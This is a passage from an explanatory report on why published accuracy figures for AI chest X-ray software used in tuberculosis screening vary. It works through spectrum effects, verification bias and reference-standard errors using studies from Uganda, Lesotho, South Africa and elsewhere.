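All three products missed more smear-negative than smear-positive disease, a weakness also seen in earlier software. In Tanzania, Breuninger, van Ginneken and colleagues (2014) tested an early version of CAD4TB in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of Pulmonary Tuberculosis in Chest Radiographs*. They found an AUC of 0.90 for smear-positive cases and 0.67 for smear-negative cases, comparing both groups with the same people without TB.

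The evidence on HIV is less consistent. HIV can weaken the immune reaction that produces the characteristic holes in the lung, so TB may look less typical on an X-ray. But the three products read the same X-rays and Lunit showed no clear loss, which suggests that the software is at least partly responsible for the gap in the other two. In KwaZulu-Natal, where 82% of the participants with HIV were taking antiretroviral drugs, Fehr and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy by HIV status. Effective treatment lets the immune system recover, which could explain that result. A later prospective study in Zambia did find a gap, with a sensitivity of 90% in people without HIV and 82% in people with it, according to *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of how CAD performs in different groups of patients.

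The mildest end of the range includes people whose disease has barely begun or has not begun yet. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* (2024) covers people who shared a household with a TB patient. Three newer programs (CAD4TB version 7, qXR version 3 and Lunit version 3.1.4) had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.91 for TB that was present at the first visit. For people who fell ill later, the AUCs on the first X-ray were 0.60 to 0.65. Many of them may have had no visible signs of TB on that X-ray, so the lower AUCs reflect the limits of what one X-ray can rule out more than a failure of the software.

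### Scars and other lung diseases

Specificity depends on what other illnesses the people without TB have, and on whether the researchers counted healthy people. Among the people in KwaZulu-Natal who gave sputum, CAD4TB version 6 had a specificity of 68.0% at a threshold of 48. These people had symptoms, a score of 25 or more, or an abnormal X-ray. Across everyone the team X-rayed, specificity would be about 80%, assuming that people without a positive sputum test did not have TB. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that their specificity of 83.6% in Uganda is also high because they counted everyone screened.

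Previous TB is the best-documented source of false alarms. It leaves scars that distort the shape and texture of the lung, the features that CAD software analyses. Kagujje, Kerkhoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Performance of Computer-Aided Detection Digital Chest X-ray Reading Technologies for Triage*, tested CAD4TB version 7 and qXR version 3 on 1,884 people with symptoms, 452 of whom had had TB before. They set a single threshold for each product to detect 90% of all TB cases. Specificity was 60.3% for CAD4TB and 61.8% for qXR in people without previous TB, but 24.0% and 22.2% in people with it.

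In that study, people with previous TB made up about a quarter of those without current TB but about 39% of CAD4TB's false alarms. Overall specificity was about 51%, but with the same software and threshold it would have been about 42% if half of the people without current TB had had TB before. A product's published specificity therefore depends heavily on the proportion of former TB patients in the study.

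Newer studies also found lower specificity in people with previous TB, although the size of the gap varies. In a South African comparison of commercial products, summarised by Chen, Pan and colleagues, qXR version 3 had a specificity of 87.3% in people without previous TB and 37.3% in people with it, at a threshold of 0.5. Some people in the previous-TB group were still on treatment, which may have widened the gap. *Sensitivity and specificity of tuberculosis screening tools in people with diabetes* (2026) reports that signs of TB on an X-ray had a specificity of 97.2% in people without previous TB and 87.6% in people with it, and that CAD4TB was also less specific in former patients. Age has a similar effect. In *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, Mungai, Ong'ang'o and colleagues (2022) found that CAD4TB version 6 was less specific among older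 people in a national survey in Kenya, which fits the higher scores of people over 40 in the Ugandan tents.

A programme cannot solve this by ignoring former patients or giving them a much higher threshold, because many of them have TB again. In Kagujje and colleagues' study 12.4% of them did, not far below the 16.9% among everyone else. Chen, Pan and colleagues suggest that staff might compare a former patient's X-ray with earlier ones, since active disease changes over time and scars do not. This only works if someone kept the earlier X-rays.

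Hospital patients have many lung problems other than TB. Biewer, Tzelios and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of digital chest x-ray analysis with artificial intelligence software*, studied people admitted to a 700-bed public hospital in Lima, Peru, in 2018 and 2019. They ran qXR version 4 at a threshold of 0.5 on two groups. Among 322 patients who had a cough or a TB risk factor but no TB, it correctly cleared 103, a specificity of 32%. Among 172 patients with neither a cough nor a risk factor, it cleared 161, or 94%. The hospital and the software were the same, so almost all of the 62-point difference must come from the patients.

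In the group with coughs or risk factors, the software marked cloudy areas on 81% of the X-rays and solid-looking patches of lung, which are common in pneumonia, on 62%. Biewer and colleagues think that acute illnesses such as pneumonia were largely responsible, perhaps along with chronic lung disease from Lima's polluted air. Previous TB explains only part of the problem, since specificity was still 40% after they excluded everyone who had had it. Version 4 of the software did no better than version 3, with an AUC of 0.78 for both.

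Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased specificity to 44%, and qXR still flagged 59 of the 65 patients with TB. The manufacturer's default was therefore a poor choice for this hospital, but even at the best available threshold, specificity was far below the 70% that qXR had reached with outpatients in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

People wrongly flagged for TB sometimes have another health problem. In *Assessment of non-tuberculosis abnormalities on digital chest x-rays with high CAD4TB scores*, Ngosa, Moonga and colleagues (2023) looked at 525 people from a survey in Zambia and South Africa who scored 70 or more with CAD4TB version 5 but had neither TB nor a history of it. Two radiologists agreed that 46.7% had some other abnormality, most often fluid or thickening around the lungs (8.8%) or an enlarged heart (5%). They did not agree on any abnormality in the other 53.3%, so other diseases may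 explain only about half of the high scores, though this share is uncertain because the radiologists often disagreed.

### Spectrum bias or spectrum effect

Many researchers call this "spectrum bias". Mulherin and Miller objected to the term in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?* (2002), and Usher-Smith and colleagues side with them. A bias is an error, and they argue that there may be none, because a test really does perform differently in different groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that an estimate from a narrow range of patients is valid for those patients. The Lima results support this view. Both 32% and 94% are correct specificities for qXR version 4, and the only mistake would be to apply one of them to the wrong group of patients.

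The argument works less well for case-control studies. The CEA result from Montreal, 35 of 36 cancers detected with no false alarms, was not a correct estimate for any other clinic, because no clinic sees only people with established cancer, healthy people and patients with diseases of other organs. "Bias" is therefore the better word here. Of the four meanings of lost accuracy, the Lima result is a real change in error rates, and the CEA result is a wrong measurement of them.

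Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect. They call it a bias only if it also changes the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease. If sensitivity rises while specificity falls, a positive result can still mean much the same as before. Among 1,781 women who had had a cervical smear, age affected the smear's sensitivity or specificity but did not amount to a bias by this definition. The distinction suits a doctor interpreting one person's result, but it is less useful to a programme manager, who has to pay for every false alarm whatever the likelihood ratio is.

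Whether researchers call the problem a spectrum bias or a spectrum effect influences how they design a study. If it is a bias, they can correct it by recruiting everyone who comes for screening in a place like the one where the tool will be used, and then report a single sensitivity and a single specificity. If it is an effect, those single figures still hide differences between groups, even when recruitment is correct. One study of an exercise test for heart disease, cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, found that a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with normal or mildly raised blood pressure, but by only 3.8 in those with higher pressure. Researchers who take this view therefore enrol a wide range of patients, describe how severe their disease was and report accuracy for each group. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend both representative recruitment and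 reporting by group. They accept case-control studies only as a fallback, with participants as similar as possible to the people the test is for.

Reporting results by group helps only if staff can tell which group a person belongs to. A nurse can ask about age, HIV and previous TB before the X-ray, but cannot know whether a person's TB is mild. Tavaziva and colleagues recommend thresholds that depend on HIV and smear status, but a clinic that uses CAD to decide who gives sputum has no smear result yet when it reads the X-ray. For severity, the most a study can do is recruit from the same kind of place where the programme will run, so that the mix of mild and severe disease is similar.

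The number of people who must be tested is another obstacle. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 points takes roughly 60 people with the disease. Where 1% of people have TB, that means testing about 6,000 people for each group that gets its own estimate. The KwaZulu-Natal team X-rayed 9,914 people and found 41 with both HIV and confirmed TB. Measuring specificity takes far fewer people, because nearly everyone screened is free of the disease. About 370 former TB patients without current disease are enough to estimate a specificity of around 60% to within five points, so a programme could measure its false alarms in that group before buying the software.

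## Confirming only the positive results (verification bias)

A study with the right mix of patients can still publish wrong figures if only some of them get the reference standard. This is usual in TB programmes, which send only flagged people for Xpert. Calculating accuracy from the tested people alone usually makes sensitivity too high and specificity too low. In two large African screening studies, this verification bias changes specificity by about 19 and 29 percentage points.

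Radiologists have known about incomplete verification since at least 1988, when Begg and McNeil listed it among the biases that can seriously hamper the assessment of new radiologic tests. It persists because testing everyone is expensive. Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* that TB surveys often limit laboratory tests to people with a symptom or an abnormal X-ray because of the cost. In the Ugandan tents, 382 of 7,219 valid Xpert results were positive, or about one in 19. If one in 1,000 of the people with the lowest scores had TB, the team would have needed another 43,886 tests to find about 44 more cases.

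### What happens to the table

Take 10,000 people like the 1,000 in the earlier two-by-two table. The software flags 80 of the 100 people with TB and 510 of the 9,900 without it. It misses 20 people with TB and correctly clears 9,390. What researchers find depends on whom they test:

| Who gets an Xpert test | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 95% | 14% |
| Everyone flagged, and one in ten of the rest | 98% | 65% | 14% |
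| Only people flagged | 100% | 0% | 14% |

In the middle row, the researchers see only 2 of the 20 missed cases, so they calculate sensitivity as 80 out of 82. They also see only 939 of the 9,390 people the software correctly cleared, but all 510 false alarms, so the calculated specificity falls to 939 out of 1,449. PPV stays the same because it uses only flagged people, and all of them had the test.

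Medicine has many examples of verification bias outside screening. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a study of pain in the lower right of the belly as a sign of appendicitis in children. The pain was 96% sensitive and 5% specific, so it was almost equally common in children with and without appendicitis and seemed useless for diagnosis. But the study used surgery as its reference standard, so it covered only 1,366 children who had had their appendix removed. Surgeons rarely operate on children without this pain, so the study included almost none of the children who had neither the pain nor appendicitis.

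### The Begg and Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a remedy in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias* (1983). Verification bias distorts the columns of the table, but each row can still be sound. If the flagged people who had the test are typical of all flagged people, the share of them with TB is a good estimate for the whole row, and the same is true of unflagged people. Researchers can then multiply each row's share by the total number of people in that row to estimate how many have TB.

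In the example, 2 of the 941 tested people in the unflagged row had TB. The whole row contains 9,410 people, so the estimated number of missed cases is 2/941 × 9,410, or 20. Sensitivity is then 80 out of 100, as it should be. In general, if the software flags *f* people and leaves *u* unflagged, and the shares found to be ill among the tested people are *a* and *b*:

- Sensitivity = *fa* ÷ (*fa* + *ub*)
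- Specificity = *u*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*u*(1 − *b*) + *f*(1 − *a*)]

The correction assumes that the decision to test someone depends only on recorded facts, such as the software's result. Among people with the same recorded facts, those tested must be as likely to be ill as those not tested. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". The name is confusing because staff may choose whom to test deliberately, as long as they record the facts they used.

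Suppose 1,000 of the 9,410 unflagged people have a cough, and 10 of the 20 missed cases are among them. Staff test everyone with a cough and one in ten of the others, and find TB in 11 of the 1,841 people they test. Applying that share to all 9,410 gives 56 missed cases and a corrected sensitivity of 59%, which is much too low. If staff recorded who had a cough, the researchers can scale up each group separately. They then get 10 missed cases in each group and the true sensitivity of 80%. If staff tested people because they looked unwell and did not record this, no calculation can recover the true sensitivity.

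The correction also fails when nobody in a group gets the test, because there is no share of positive results to scale up. It is very imprecise when few unflagged people are tested. In the first example, the estimate of 20 missed cases comes from two positive tests. If chance had produced five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 62%.

### The Ugandan study, worked by hand

Sung and colleagues published enough detail to try the correction on real data. Among people with an Xpert result, 2,630 scored 0.5 or more, and 327 of them tested positive. Another 4,587 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and 55 of them tested positive. (These add up to 7,217, two fewer than the published total.) Among tested people alone, a threshold of 0.5 has a sensitivity of 86% (327/382) and a specificity of 66% (4,532/6,835).

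These figures leave out everyone who scored under 0.1. Scaling up each score band gives the following:

| Score | People screened | Xpert results | Positive | Share positive | Estimated cases among everyone screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 1,226 | 1,148 | 272 | 23.7% | 290 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1,616 | 1,482 | 55 | 3.7% | 60 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 6,107 | 4,587 | 55 | 1.2% | 73 |
| Under 0.1 | 43,886 | 0 | – | unknown | ? |

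The bottom row holds 83% of the people and no results, so the Begg and Greenes correction cannot fill it. That is why Sung and colleagues' sensitivity depends on an assumed share. They supported their main choice, 0.1%, with data from another Ugandan study that had given everyone an Xpert test. The next table compares the hand calculation with their estimates:

| Assumed share with TB among people scoring under 0.1 | Missed cases this adds | Sensitivity at 0.5, by hand | Sung and colleagues' estimate |
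|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83% | – |
| 0.1% | 44 | 75% | 79.1% |
| 0.3% | 132 | 63% | 65.6% |

Specificity hardly changes. Calculated by hand, it is 95.2% under all three assumptions, and Sung and colleagues estimate 94.8% with either of theirs. Counting 88 more people as ill adds substantially to the few hundred cases but removes very few from the more than 52,000 people without TB.

The hand calculation gives lower sensitivities than those published, mostly because of the first five months. Sung and colleagues based their main estimates on the 45,758 people screened after the threshold had dropped to 0.1. When they added the earlier participants as a check, sensitivity at a threshold of 0.65 fell from 75.0% to 72.4%. The programme's early data also suggested lower sensitivity. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing implementation of artificial intelligence-informed digital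 X-ray screening for tuberculosis*, estimated 75.8% at a threshold of 0.5 for the first 15,375 people, even though they assumed that nobody scoring under 0.1 had TB. That estimate came from only 157 positive results, and the team used statistical prediction to fill in missing results for people with higher scores.

Neither assumption about the untested people is safe. Among people who scored between 0.1 and 0.2, 0.8% tested positive, and the rate just under 0.1 is probably similar. Most people under 0.1 may score far lower, though, which would pull the group's average down. A rate of 0.3% looks pessimistic, but it isn't absurd, because the team chose neighbourhoods where it expected a lot of TB. At that rate, about 1.1% of everyone screened would have had TB, so low scorers would still have been much less likely to be ill than the average person screened.

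Verification bias can raise or lower the AUC. Among tested people alone, the AUC is about 0.84, calculated from the score bands. Sung and colleagues estimate that it is 0.92 for everyone screened if 0.1% of the low scorers are ill, and 0.83 if 0.3% are. Leaving out tens of thousands of healthy people with very low scores lowers the AUC, because the software ranks them below ill people most easily. Leaving out ill people with very low scores raises it, because they are the software's worst mistakes. At 0.1%, the missing healthy people have the larger effect, and at 0.3% the two effects nearly cancel out.

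### Differences that come from who was counted

Verification bias can therefore make a tool look worse as well as better. Sung and colleagues point out that three earlier studies of qXR version 3 reported specificities from under 50% to 62% at thresholds that detected 90% of cases. The Ugandan estimate was 83.6% at almost the same sensitivity. Someone comparing the papers might conclude that the software worked far better in Uganda, or that it had lost 20 points of specificity or more elsewhere.

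The earlier studies counted only people with valid Xpert results, who mostly had symptoms or abnormal X-rays. Counting the Ugandan data the same way gives 93% sensitivity and 48% specificity at a threshold of 0.3, and 88% and 59% at a threshold of 0.4. At 90% sensitivity, specificity would be between 48% and 59%, in the same range as the earlier studies. Most of the apparent advantage comes from adding 43,886 people to the count. Counting only tested people also brings the AUC in line with earlier work. It is 0.84, in the middle of the 0.76 to 0.88 range that most earlier screening studies reported, according to Sung and colleagues.

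A biased figure is still useful if the direction of the bias is known. When flagged people are more likely to get the confirmatory test, a study of tested people normally overestimates sensitivity and underestimates specificity. If sensitivity among tested people is 70%, a health ministry can reject the tool for a programme that needs 90%, because the true figure is probably lower than 70%. It should not reject a tool for community screening because specificity among tested people is 60%, since specificity among everyone screened may be far higher.

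To predict how many Xpert cartridges it needs for a village, a programme needs the specificity for everyone it will screen. To decide whether CAD could reduce testing among people who already have a cough or an abnormal X-ray, it needs the specificity for that group, as long as staff tested nearly all of them. Verification bias overlaps with the spectrum effect here, because testing only people with symptoms also changes the mix of patients.

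### Six ways to count the untested in Lesotho

Staff in Lesotho's 2019 national TB survey asked participants about symptoms, X-rayed them, and requested sputum only from those who had a symptom or whose X-ray looked abnormal to the clinician on site. Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues later ran CAD4TB version 7 on the X-rays of 17,070 participants (*Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*, 2024). Of these, 11,177 had not qualified for a sputum test, and another 679 had qualified but had no clear result. TB status was known for the remaining 5,214, of whom 142 had TB.

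Vanobberghen and colleagues compared six ways of dealing with the other 11,856. The table gives the results at a threshold of 13 on the software's 0–100 scale.

| Treatment of people without a result | Estimated prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 2.7% | 90.1% | 55.4% |
| Count them all as healthy | 0.83% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| Count those who did not qualify as healthy, leave out the rest | 0.87% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
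| Predict all their results from the tested people | 1.1% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| Count those who did not qualify as healthy, predict the rest | 0.89% | 89.7% | 74.2% |
| Latent class model, which also allows for errors in Xpert and culture | 1.2% | 83.2% | 74.9% |

Estimated TB prevalence ranges from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on the method. Five of the six methods give between 0.83% and 1.2%. The sixth gives 2.72% (142 of 5,214) because it leaves out the two-thirds of participants who were least likely to have TB. Vanobberghen and colleagues' best estimate, from a separate calculation, was 0.97%.

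Sensitivity is the same in the top three rows because they all use the same 142 cases, of which the software flagged 128. Specificity is 55% when the untested people are left out and at least 74% otherwise. The team wanted a sensitivity above 90% and preferably a specificity above 70%, following WHO criteria. With the same images and threshold, the software would have missed the specificity target by 15 points if the untested people had been left out, but it meets the target when they are counted as healthy.

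Predicting results for untested people is probably worse here than assuming that they are healthy. The predictions require that tests be missing at random, which Vanobberghen and colleagues consider implausible for people who never qualified for testing. The model learned from people who had a symptom or an abnormal X-ray but had to predict results for people who had neither. Across 80 rounds of prediction, it added an average of 41 cases, with a range of 15 to 222.

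The assumption is easier to accept for the 679 people who qualified but had no result. For 252 of them, the laboratory culture was contaminated, which probably has little to do with whether they had TB. Another 138 could not produce sputum and 99 did not return with a sample, which may well be related to how ill they were.

Vanobberghen and colleagues conclude that counting all untested people as healthy is good enough. They estimate that about five of the 11,177 people who did not qualify had TB, which would make the calculated sensitivity at most 4 points too high. This estimate is based on the assumption that the clinicians' X-ray readings caught 94.7% of TB in people without symptoms, the same share as in people with symptoms. That may be optimistic, because TB without symptoms tends to be milder. But the clinicians had instructions to call an X-ray abnormal if in doubt, so they would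 have missed little that was visible.

The only direct evidence comes from 128 people who did not qualify for testing but whom staff tested anyway, for unknown reasons. None had TB, but that result is compatible with a true share of up to about 2%, and so with either five missed cases or 50. If 0.3% of the people who did not qualify had TB, as in the pessimistic assumption for Uganda, there would be 34 more cases, and the software's sensitivity could be as low as 73%. Testing a random sample of these people would provide an estimate of how many cases were missed.

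### The test that decides who gets tested

The clinicians' own readings in Lesotho had a sensitivity of 97.9%, compared with 47.2% when the calculation used a central radiologist's reading wherever there was one. Much of the gap arose because the clinicians had been told to over-read. But their readings also decided who gave sputum. If a clinician overlooked TB in someone without symptoms, nobody tested that person, and the missed case was not counted. Among people with symptoms, who qualified for sputum testing whatever their X-ray looked like, the clinicians' sensitivity was 94.7%.

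The same advantage can distort a comparison of two CAD products. Suppose products A and B each flag 80 of 100 people with TB, including 65 flagged by both. If a programme uses A to decide whose sputum to test, it confirms A's 80 cases and never learns about the 15 that only B would have found. Product A then appears to have a sensitivity of 100% and B one of 81% (65 of 80), although both actually detect 80% of cases. The programme therefore cannot tell from its own records alone whether to switch products.

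### "Missed cases" in programme data

Programmes' published estimates of the cases they miss also need careful reading. In *Performance of chest X-ray with computer-aided detection*, Marquez, Carpio and colleagues (2025) estimated that raising the qXR threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 in TB case finding in the Philippines would have increased the share of molecular tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. Chen, Pan and colleagues, who cite these figures, call them "pseudo-estimates" because the programme did not test most of the people whom the software left unflagged.

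The 4.4% missed at a threshold of 0.5 includes only cases that someone found, and the programme did little testing below the threshold, so the software's sensitivity may be lower than 95.6%. Suppose the programme knew of 1,000 cases, of which 44 scored under 0.5 and 100 under 0.68. If another 150 people with TB scored under 0.5 and were never tested, the software would actually have missed 17% of cases at the lower threshold and 22% at the higher one.

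The difference in missed cases between the two thresholds is more reliable than either total. In this example, raising the threshold misses 56 more cases, however many people already went home undetected, provided that the programme tested nearly everyone who scored between 0.5 and 0.68. A manager can weigh those 56 cases against the tests saved, but cannot tell from the data how many cases the programme already misses.

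Many programmes collect no information about people below the threshold. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in the Tondo district of Manila where staff referred people for sputum tests if their CAD4TB version 7 score passed a threshold. In Chhattisgarh, India, three public health facilities ran qXR version 3 on 2,745 chest X-rays taken for any reason in 2023 and 2024, according to *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening*. The software flagged 363 people, and doctors confirmed TB in 162 of them, a PPV of 45%. Of the 51 flagged people without symptoms, 20 had TB. Nobody knows how many of the 2,382 people the software did not flag had TB.

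Facilities in Chhattisgarh also reported 80% more TB cases than in the same months a year earlier. This supports the claim that the programme found people the old routine had missed, although a comparison with the previous year cannot rule out other causes. The increase does not measure the tool's sensitivity, because a tool that misses half of all cases can still increase the number found.

Even the PPV in Chhattisgarh may be too high. Doctors confirmed some cases with laboratory tests and others by clinical judgement, which for TB usually draws on the chest X-ray. If a doctor's diagnosis relied on the same shadow that the software had flagged, the doctor and the software would agree more often than they should. Kohn and colleagues call this incorporation bias.

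### Different reference standards for different results

In partial verification, described above, some people get no reference standard, and researchers either leave them out or guess whether they have the condition. Some studies avoid this by giving everyone a reference standard, but which one depends on the tool's result. For example, flagged people might have a biopsy, while doctors only check on the others a few months later. This is differential verification, and it causes errors whenever the two standards would give different results for the same person.

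In a study of 958 adults with an injured elbow, the screening test for a fracture was whether the patient could fully straighten the arm. All 647 who could not had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, only 58 had an X-ray, which showed a fracture in two. The researchers later followed up the other 253 and found problems in three. Kohn and colleagues treat the 58 as a random sample and calculate that about six more of the 253 had a fracture that an X-ray would have shown but that caused no trouble. On this estimate, the test missed about 11 fractures rather than the five the study counted, so the published sensitivity and specificity were both too high.

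Researchers sometimes have no choice but to leave some negative results unconfirmed. In a large American study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 55 of them had an angiogram, an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels, and it revealed a clot in five. None of the other 76 developed an embolism during follow-up. The investigators reported, as an upper limit, that 96% of patients with such scans had no clot. If clots had been as common in the 76 as in the 55, the figure would be 91%.

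The direction of the error depends on the disease. If mild cases can heal without treatment, some people who were ill when the tool cleared them will look healthy at follow-up, and sensitivity and specificity will both look too high. If the disease can develop during the follow-up period, doctors will count some people who were healthy when screened as missed cases, and both measures will look too low.

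Studies of TB screening can make the second kind of error. Some household contacts of TB patients fall ill months after a clear X-ray, and a study that followed unflagged people for a year would count them as cases the software missed. A study of eye disease could go wrong in the other direction if it sent flagged patients to a specialist for a full examination but had a technician recheck everyone else's photographs. The study would then find damage that doesn't show in a photograph only in flagged patients, so it would never count that damage as missed.

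## Errors in the test used as the truth

A study's figures can be wrong even if everyone in it gets the same reference standard, because the reference standard makes mistakes. TB tests make many mistakes. In national surveys in Kenya, South Africa, Namibia and Lesotho between 2015 and 2019, Xpert missed between 23% and 38% of the people whose sputum grew TB bacteria in culture (Mukherjee, Ndayizigye and colleagues, 2026, *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa*). Culture misses cases too, so Xpert probably missed more than that.

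### How the mistakes change the tool's figures

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for the sensitivity and specificity that a study will report when its reference standard is imperfect. Let *p* be the prevalence, *Se* and *Sp* the tool's true sensitivity and specificity, and *r* and *q* the sensitivity and specificity of the reference standard. Then:

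- Apparent sensitivity = [*p* × *r* × *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *Sp*)] ÷ [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]
- Apparent specificity = [*p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *Sp*] ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*) × *q*]

Sensitivity is calculated as the share of people the reference standard calls ill, rightly or wrongly, whom the tool flags. The formulas assume that the two tests make their mistakes independently. This means that, among people who are ill, the tool is as likely to flag those the reference standard misses as those it finds. A similar condition applies to people who are well.

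In a group of 10,000 people, 5% of whom have TB, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 450 of the 500 people with TB and 950 of the 9,500 without it. If the reference standard finds only 30% of cases, or 150 people, and raises no false alarms, the tool flags 135 of those 150, so its apparent sensitivity is still 90%. But the other 350 people with TB count as healthy in the study, so the 315 of them that the tool flags count as false alarms. Apparent specificity falls to 8,585 out of 9,850, or 87%.

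| Reference standard | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Apparent PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90% | 90% | 32% |
| Finds 30% of cases, no false alarms | 90% | 87% | 10% |
| Finds 30% of cases, false alarms in 1% of healthy people | 59% | 87% | 10% |

A loss of only three points in measured specificity lowers measured PPV from 32% to 10%. Staff in the field, who can calculate only PPV, would conclude that nine in ten flags are wrong, when about two in three are.

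The bottom row shows that rare false alarms in the reference standard can lower the tool's measured sensitivity more than a large number of missed cases. False alarms in one per cent of the healthy people add 95 people to the 150 correctly identified cases. The tool rightly clears most of these 95, and the study counts each person it clears as a missed case.

Researchers who know how accurate the reference standard is can use the formulas in reverse to estimate a test's true accuracy. In an example from Sherwin, a test has an apparent sensitivity of 76% and an apparent specificity of 80% in 110 patients. If the reference standard is 90% sensitive and 85% specific, the corrected figures are 91% and 86%. If it is 75% sensitive and 90% specific, they are 85% and 100%, though the formula gives an impossible 101.5% for specificity. Such a result can come from chance in a small study, but it can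 also mean that the assumed accuracy of the reference standard is wrong or that the test and the reference standard do not make mistakes independently.

### When both tests miss the same people

X-rays and sputum tests both find advanced TB more easily than early TB. Someone with a cavity in the lung tends to have an obvious X-ray and to cough up many bacteria. The two tests' errors can therefore be related even though the tests work by different mechanisms, which is the condition under which Sherwin considers independence reasonable. The products that Tavaziva and colleagues tested were 12 to 17 percentage points less sensitive when a microscope showed no bacteria in the sputum, so the software's misses and the laboratory's misses clearly overlap.

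Suppose that 150 of the 500 people with TB have advanced disease, and the reference standard detects only those 150. The tool flags 147 of them, but only 153 of the 350 people with early disease. Its true sensitivity is 300 out of 500, or 60%, but the study reports 147 out of 150, or 98%. Reported sensitivity is higher when the tool and the reference standard miss more of the same people.

A study can misestimate a new test's accuracy even when the test's errors only partly overlap with those of the reference standard. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example with 20% prevalence and a reference standard that detects half of all cases and gives no false positives. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. If the two tests' errors are independent, the study reports 80% sensitivity and 82% specificity. If the tests have a correlation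 of 0.4 among ill people, it reports 96% sensitivity, which is too high, and 84% specificity, which is still too low.

### One sputum sample or several

A South African study measured how much a better reference standard changes the estimated accuracy of X-ray screening software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* reports on 483 adults in Khayelitsha who lived with a patient with drug-resistant TB. Between 2014 and 2017, the team X-rayed them all and asked each for a sputum sample, whether or not they had symptoms. It then collected two or three more samples from each person after they inhaled a salty mist that loosens sputum. Nobody received preventive treatment, and the team followed them for a median of 4.6 years.

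Testing a single ordinary sample with Xpert, as most programmes do, found 7 of the 23 people who had TB at the first visit. Testing additional samples with Xpert and culture found the other 16, 7 of whom had been unable to cough up a sample without help. The table gives the median score from each AI program.

| Group | People | CAD4TB 7.0 (0–100) | qXR 3.0.0 (0–1) | Lunit 3.1.4 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
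| TB found by the ordinary sample | 7 | 75 | 0.88 | 81 |
| TB found only by extra samples | 16 | 57 | 0.44 | 68 |
| TB diagnosed during follow-up | 38 | 12 | 0.16 | 3 |
| No TB diagnosed | 422 | 8 | 0.01 | 1 |

Scores were lower in the 16 extra cases, as expected if the ordinary sample mostly finds advanced disease. The effect on sensitivity depends on the threshold. At 0.5, qXR flagged about five of the seven ordinary cases but only eight of the 16 extra ones, so its sensitivity falls from 72% to 57% when the study counts everyone with TB. The sensitivity of CAD4TB and Lunit hardly changed, at about 70% and 87%. The ordinary group had only seven people, so each person changes its sensitivity by 14 percentage points, and the difference between the products may be due to chance.

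The effect on false alarms is clearer. Depending on the product, 30% to 35% of people who scored above the threshold but whom the ordinary sample did not identify proved to have TB, either in the extra samples or during follow-up. The published percentages for qXR imply that it flagged 39 people, of whom the ordinary sample confirmed five, a PPV of 13%. The extra samples found TB in another eight, which raises the PPV to 33%. Counting the four more who fell ill later as correct flags would give 44%, but that is generous, because some may have caught TB again after the X-ray.

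All of qXR's remaining 22 false alarms were in people who had had TB before, as were 46 of Lunit's 53. So nearly everyone flagged in this group had TB at the time, developed it later or had had it before. These people had been living with a TB patient, and almost 5% of them were ill at the first visit, so hidden cases would make up a smaller share of the false alarms in an ordinary village. The study also used an older version of Xpert that is less sensitive than Xpert Ultra.

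A health worker who rules out TB because of a negative Xpert result will send some of these people home with the disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* leaves open how programmes should follow them up.

### Active disease or any sign of TB

Sometimes the reference standard measures a different condition from the one the programme wants to find. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) tested three products on X-rays of migrants applying to enter the United States, taken in 18 countries from 2014 to 2017. It compared the products' scores with sputum culture for 1,769 people and with an expert radiologist's reading for 2,812.

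| Product | AUC, culture | AUC, radiologist | Specificity at about 90% sensitivity, culture | Specificity at 90% sensitivity, radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit 4.9.0 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 55% | 46% |
| qXR 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 32% | 38% |
| CAD4TB 6 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 23% | 55% |

CAD4TB came last when judged against culture but had the highest specificity when judged against the radiologists' readings. Culture finds living bacteria, while the radiologists also counted signs of old, healed TB as positive. Gelaw and colleagues suggest that Lunit is better at recognising active disease and CAD4TB at recognising scars, perhaps because the companies trained their software on different kinds of labels.

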